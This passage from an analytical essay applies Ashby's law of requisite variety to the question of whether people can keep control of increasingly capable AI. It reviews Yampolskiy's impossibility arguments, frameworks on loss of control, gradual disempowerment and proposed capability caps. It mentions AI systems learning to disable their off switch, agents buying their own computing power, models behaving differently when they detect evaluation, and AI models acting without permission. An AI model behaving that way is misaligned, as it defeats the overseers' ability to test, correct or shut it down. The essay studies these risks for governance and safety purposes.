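2. Its actions affect things people care about, so it is a source of disturbances that people have to regulate.
3. Under Ashby's law, a regulator with too few responses cannot keep outcomes acceptable.
4. People's capacity to respond grows slowly, if at all, while AI becomes more capable every year.
5. People will therefore lose control of the outcomes they care about.

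Ashby's law supports step 3 only if no single response produces the same outcome for many different disturbances. The other steps can also be questioned.

### What Yampolskiy proves

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might react to the order "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it does not wait for an order and may stop at a gym because exercise would do the passenger good.

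According to Yampolskiy, none of the four types of control can guarantee that people are both safe and in control. Explicit control fails because a machine told to "Disobey!" violates the order whatever it does. Delegated control fails because the AI would act on what people would want if they were wiser. Those wiser people would be very different from the people alive now, so the people alive now would be neither safe nor in charge. Implicit and aligned control are compromises between these extremes.

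The paradox shows that no machine can obey every possible order, but regulation does not require that. A thermostat can keep a room warm even though it cannot obey the order "Disobey!". Yampolskiy's demand for certainty is harder to dismiss. If AI could wipe out humanity, even a 1 per cent chance each year would add up to 63 per cent over a century. But this is an argument about how much risk to accept, and Yampolskiy allows that people could give up some of an AI's capability for more control, with a result that could be "very beneficial" and carry "only a limited degree of risk".

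Some of the evidence from computer science consists of proofs. Alfonseca and colleagues, whom Yampolskiy quotes, proved that no checker can tell for every program whether it will harm people. If one could, it could also be used to find out whether any harmless calculation ever finishes. Somebody would add an instruction to harm people as soon as the calculation finishes, then check whether the resulting program is harmful. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every calculation, whether it finishes.

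Engineers can choose to build only programs they can check, so they do not need a checker for every program. Yampolskiy replies that few will take the trouble. Safety researchers made up about 1 per cent of attendees at a leading AI conference. Even if each were ten times as productive as other researchers, they would have at most a 9 per cent chance of building the first AI with general human abilities. This estimate assumes that nobody else pays attention to safety, which is too pessimistic now that leading companies delay models over safety concerns. Still, developers train neural networks instead of writing them line by line, so they cannot easily restrict themselves to systems they know how to check.

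Yampolskiy also relies on the good regulator theorem, arguing that people would need a model of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) and could not have one. But Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest optimal regulators respond to each state of the system in only one way, which does not require understanding. Yampolskiy argues in another proof that anyone who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions would be just as intelligent, which is impossible by definition. Yet a poor chess player who cannot predict a champion's moves can still predict that the champion will win and that every move will be legal. A regulator mostly needs predictions like these, about which outcomes are likely and which are impossible.

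### Whether a more capable AI has more variety

Chess also shows that capability and variety are different. In a position with 32 legal moves, a beginner who moves at random produces 5 bits of variety. A strong program that always plays the same best move in that position produces none, but it is much harder to beat because it finds the move its opponent cannot answer.

Suppose a regulator has a good response to 990 of 1,000 possible disturbances. If disturbances arise at random, it fails one time in a hundred. If an opponent knows which ten the regulator cannot handle and can choose which disturbances occur, the regulator fails every time, even though neither the disturbances nor the responses have changed. A hostile AI could also drop the habits that make ordinary AI agents easier to regulate, such as accepting the first offer. An AI could be hostile in this sense without hating anyone,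 if it had a goal that regulators were preventing it from reaching.

If an AI is not hostile, its extra capability often does not affect anything people want to protect. An AI may be able to schedule trains in a million ways, but each train will still be on time, late or cancelled. The first two steps of the argument therefore do not show that people need more responses as AI improves. People need more responses if the new abilities lead to new kinds of harm, or if the AI searches for gaps in their defences.

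The volume of work can overwhelm people even if no AI is working against them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives the example of courts, which face fake evidence that is easy to generate with AI and hard to check. A public body that can answer one request for information within the legal deadline may miss it if a thousand requests arrive at once. In both cases the institution loses some control, although no AI gains any.

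### An AI that asks for help

In one version of the forum argument, a perfectly honest AI refers a decision to people whenever it is unsure what they want. According to the argument, people may still fall behind as the AI takes on more work, unless they find ways to think faster, the number of important decisions stays constant, or they manage to explain what they want once and for all.

Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a day and refers one in 10,000 to people, who then receive 100 a day. If it later makes ten million a day, they will receive 1,000, unless the AI can safely refer only one in 100,000. Whether people can keep up depends on how well the AI identifies the decisions that matter to them.

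People can also make fewer, broader decisions. A central bank sets an inflation target without fixing the price of bread, and a delivery company tells its drivers where to take parcels but not when to brake. This is Ashby's option of accepting more outcomes, and people already run most large organisations this way.

However, broad goals give an AI little information. If people only say once a year whether an AI-run economy is doing well or badly, ten years of verdicts carry at most 10 bits, enough to choose among 1,024 ways of running it. Everything else about how the economy runs must come from the AI's designers, its training and whatever aims it has acquired. If those are good, 10 bits may be plenty. Otherwise, people may favour whichever system is best at making the economy look healthy in the yearly verdict.

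### Whether a well-meaning AI is a disturbance

An AI that reliably brings about what people want is part of the regulator, not a disturbance, like the air-conditioners in Ashby's example of twenty men and 2,000 rooms. Its capability adds to people's own.

Yampolskiy accepts that a less intelligent party can benefit from a more intelligent one, as babies do from their parents, but points out that babies are not in control. In his view, humanity would be "either protected or respected, but not both". This objection is about who decides. Ashby's law cannot settle it, because a baby's temperature can be perfectly regulated even when the baby has no say in it.

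OpenAI has taken a similar view. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, warn in a post that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

People also dispute whether a superintelligence could control its own effects. The forum essay *The Control Problem* questions the assumption that long-term safety must be possible in principle. It notes that the mathematician David Hilbert still declared "We will know!" after Kurt Gödel had proved that some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved. It also allows that the problem may be very hard rather than impossible, as flying once was. When a reader objected that a well-meaning AI would deliberately steer events towards good outcomes, the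 reply was that steering requires feedback from the outside world and that no AI could obtain enough of it. Ashby's law applies to AI regulators as well as human ones, but it implies only that they will have limits, and people have always lived with limited regulators.

It is harder to tell a well-meaning AI from one that merely behaves well during tests. If one design in 1,024 were safe, picking it out would take only 10 bits of selection. But a dangerous system that recognises a test can give the same answers as a safe one, and further tests of the same kind then add no information.

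### Switching it off

Shutdown is a single response that works against many kinds of problem. A system that has really stopped does no further harm, whether it was hostile, faulty or misled, and nobody has to understand it first. AI's variety would not matter much if shutdown always worked and people could always live with the result, but both conditions may fail.

Yampolskiy quotes Theodore Kaczynski, who murdered three people in a campaign against modern technology, as predicting that people would drift into such dependence on machines "that turning them off would amount to suicide". The prediction does not require the machines to have goals. If AI systems ran food deliveries, hospitals and the power grid, switching them off would itself push several essential variables outside their limits.

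Dependence on an AI system also increases how much people need to know before shutting it down. Suppose a disaster would cause 1,000 units of harm and a shutdown would certainly prevent it. If the shutdown itself causes 10 units of harm, it is worth ordering when the chance of disaster exceeds 1 per cent, so a vague suspicion is enough. If dependence raises the harm from a shutdown to 500 units, the chance must exceed 50 per cent. People then need a diagnosis, and so lose the main advantage of a blanket response, which is not needing one.

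They could lose less by stopping only some systems or by keeping other ways to do the work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* recommends giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps, as if promoting an employee, and taking responsibility away when it does worse than what it replaced. Its main example is Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 people and cut back on hiring. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the company began hiring again. Klarna could recover because it could still hire people who knew how to do the job.

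Shutdown must also work when someone orders it. Yampolskiy cites research on how a system that learns from rewards could learn to disable its off switch because it earns nothing while off. Researchers have designed some learning methods that remove this incentive, but it is unclear whether every method can be made safe in this way. A system may also have copies elsewhere. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power. Closing one account would not stop such an agent. Authorities would need to know which computers it was using and have the power to shut them all down.

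### Control as setting and achieving goals

The argument so far has mostly been about controlling AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell, argues that this leaves out what people want control for. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, or a fair lottery, which no one can win reliably. Controlling one step towards a goal may also not be enough to achieve it, since a farmer with a good harvest still goes hungry if he cannot cook.

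An *entity* is whoever sets the goals, such as a person, company or country, and its *system* is whatever it uses to achieve them. Whether something is under control therefore depends on the entity and the goal. A shepherd with a dog can control where a flock goes without controlling each sheep. Similarly, people might achieve their goals for the food supply without being able to direct every AI system involved.

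Chin and colleagues list four things that an entity needs to be in control:

- It must be able to set goals and change them later.
- Its system must have a working *control loop*, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts.
- The system must have requisite variety.
- The goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole.

AI can help or harm each of these. For example, a navigation program can suggest a new route when a road closes, but a company may adopt a strategy written by AI without checking it against the company's values. At Starbucks Korea in 2026, an AI tool allegedly suggested a slogan for a promotion that many people took as mocking the victims of a massacre. Seven people took part in the four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments.

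The distinction between *intrinsic variety* (what a system can do) and *effective variety* (what it will do) applies to human institutions as well as to AI. In 2014 the Swiss air force had fighter jets but flew them only in office hours, so it needed French and Italian help when an incident happened outside those hours. A regulator with the legal power to suspend an AI system but no staff on duty at night has the same weakness. New tools and laws increase a regulator's effective variety only if people use them.

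The fourth requirement can conflict with the third, because rules that keep a part of the system aligned usually reduce what it can do. If a delivery company prescribes every turn, its drivers stay on the route but cannot get round a closed road. A company that gives its drivers complete freedom may lose a lorry and its cargo. Chin and colleagues call this a trade-off between variety and alignment, and expect managers to keep adjusting the balance.

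Yampolskiy uses much the same conflict as evidence that control is impossible. A superintelligence would need to invent new responses to cope safely with an unpredictable world, but limiting its inventions would take away the variety it needs. The argument is convincing if a single AI must deal with everything. But a company can usually divide the work, giving wide freedom to a system that designs drugs and very little to the one that orders the chemicals.

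### Advice for humanity as a whole

Chin and colleagues apply their four requirements to humanity, which has no central authority and no agreed list of goals. They recommend changing humanity's goals slowly, so that people can see whether the new ones do any good. They think the slowness of international institutions may be an advantage. Slowness makes sense when deciding what kind of future to aim for, but not when responding to an AI system that is already causing harm.

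They warn against handing decisions about war to AI merely because an enemy might do so. Unlike earlier weapons, which changed only what armies could do, AI may also change who decides what they do.

Chin and colleagues worry that variety could fall as the shared mistakes of a few models replace many independent human mistakes. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the language models that businesses accessed through programming interfaces. Chin and colleagues suggest obligations that grow with a company's importance, like those for the world's largest banks, whose regulators keep the strictest of five categories empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. They also favour helping new competitors, though this will achieve less if models from different companies continue to make many of the same mistakes.

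On alignment, they worry that AI increasingly determines which ideas people see. They propose slowing recommendations to people whose views are changing quickly, checking random samples of what the systems recommend, and favouring content that appeals across political divides. Someone would have to decide whose views were changing too fast, which would give that person considerable power over public opinion.

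The framework organises cases but does not show how likely any of them is. It also counts missing a train as a loss of control, so the phrase covers events of very different importance. Its most useful distinction is therefore between failures that people can recover from and those that grow until recovery is impossible. Chin and colleagues think people should aim to keep failures recoverable, since they cannot prevent every failure.

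### Losing control without a takeover

Some losses of control might be too gradual for anyone to notice in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises the theory of *gradual disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues put forward in 2025. They argue that as AI takes over more of the work of the economy, culture and governments, incentives could lead each of these to stop serving human preferences. People would end up unable to command resources or influence what happens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from gaining too much, and strengthening people's own influence.

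In Ashby's terms, gradual disempowerment mainly reduces the regulator's variety. A strike works only while employers need workers, and a boycott only while companies need the boycotters' money. If AI did the work and other AI systems did most of the buying, people could still strike and boycott, but neither would change the outcome. The argument therefore depends on people losing their economic importance and failing to protect their influence in other ways, such as through the law, rather than on a hostile AI or any great gap in capability.

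One response is to let AI do the regulating. Among the predictions that Yampolskiy quotes is that, to keep up with AI, "the laws will have to be written by hyperintelligences as well". Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligence with limited powers could be a legitimate authority. Rost tests this imagined authority on six requirements:

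- People can accept the reasons for its decisions (*legitimacy*).
- It has to answer for what it does (*accountability*).
- People can correct it or shut it down (*corrigibility*).
- It cannot interfere in their lives as it pleases (*non-domination*).
- It handles only what lower levels of government cannot (*subsidiarity*).
- It withstands shocks (*resilience*).

Rost finds structural failures on four of the six. Better institutions might fix the problems with subsidiarity and resilience. The problems with legitimacy and non-domination are deeper, because citizens could not follow the authority's reasons or effectively challenge its decisions. Rost points out that existing theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. People accept central banks, for instance, partly because legislators can judge their performance and take their powers away. If the cognitive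 gap were large enough, several safeguards would weaken together, because they all depend on people being able to judge what the authority does.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, which Rost discusses, partly answers this argument. Raz holds that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, so they need to check only its record, not its reasoning. This resembles regulating by outcomes and has the same weakness, because a good record is weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen.

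Some of this strain may already be visible. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the same six requirements to rate six existing arrangements for governing AI. At one end is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict reoffending. It predicts no better than untrained volunteers and is opaque mainly because its maker keeps the method secret, which a court could order it to disclose. At the other end are the most advanced models, some of which detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently. Publishing everything about such a model would not solve that problem. Rost made all the ratings alone and acknowledges that the most capable systems also have the weakest rules, so the cases cannot show whether capability or weak rules cause the strain.

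### Whether institutions set the pace

Step 4 may compare the wrong speeds. The effects of AI depend on how fast people and organisations adopt it as well as on how capable it is. A hospital may take years to let an AI system prescribe drugs, however capable the system is, and regulators can use that time to prepare.

Slow adoption of AI protects only those who can decide whether to adopt it. The Philadelphia police had not adopted Claude when it sent them a false tip, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without permission. Competition may also push organisations to adopt AI before they can supervise it, and gradual disempowerment could result from many such decisions, each sensible for the organisation that makes it. The slowness of institutions is therefore more reassuring about AI that works inside them than about agents that act on them from outside.

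### A limit on the gap itself

AI companies have begun to propose directly limiting the capability gap between AI and people. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reported. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could rise as safety measures and people's own abilities improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, Faisal reports.

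Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei's measures slow AI development, while OpenAI's proposal would stop it at each limit until the safeguards were ready.

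A cap on capability would attenuate variety at the source by reducing what AI can do in the first place, which leaves people with less to respond to. Yampolskiy allows that capability could be traded for control in a similar way. A cap should also make oversight easier, since the overseers in Engels and colleagues' games generally did worse as the gap in ability between them and the systems they oversaw grew.

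The companies would need a way to measure the gap. Pachocki has suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model's average uncertainty about the next word is 3 bits, its perplexity is 2³, or 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model might have an uncertainty of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

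Such a cap might lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful actions. That training can make a model better at running a business or breaking into a computer without making it better at predicting text.

A fixed limit on computing power would restrict capability less and less as algorithms improve, because developers would need less computing power to train equally capable models.

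Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model can affect. Two copies of the same model have the same perplexity even if one can only answer questions and the other can move money. A cap on each model wouldn't limit how many copies a company runs either, so a million copies no more capable than people could still overwhelm a court or a regulator. A cap would therefore have to come with limits on what AI systems may do and how many a company may run. It would also need to cover companies that never signed the agreement, because any one of them could build the system that the others had agreed not to.
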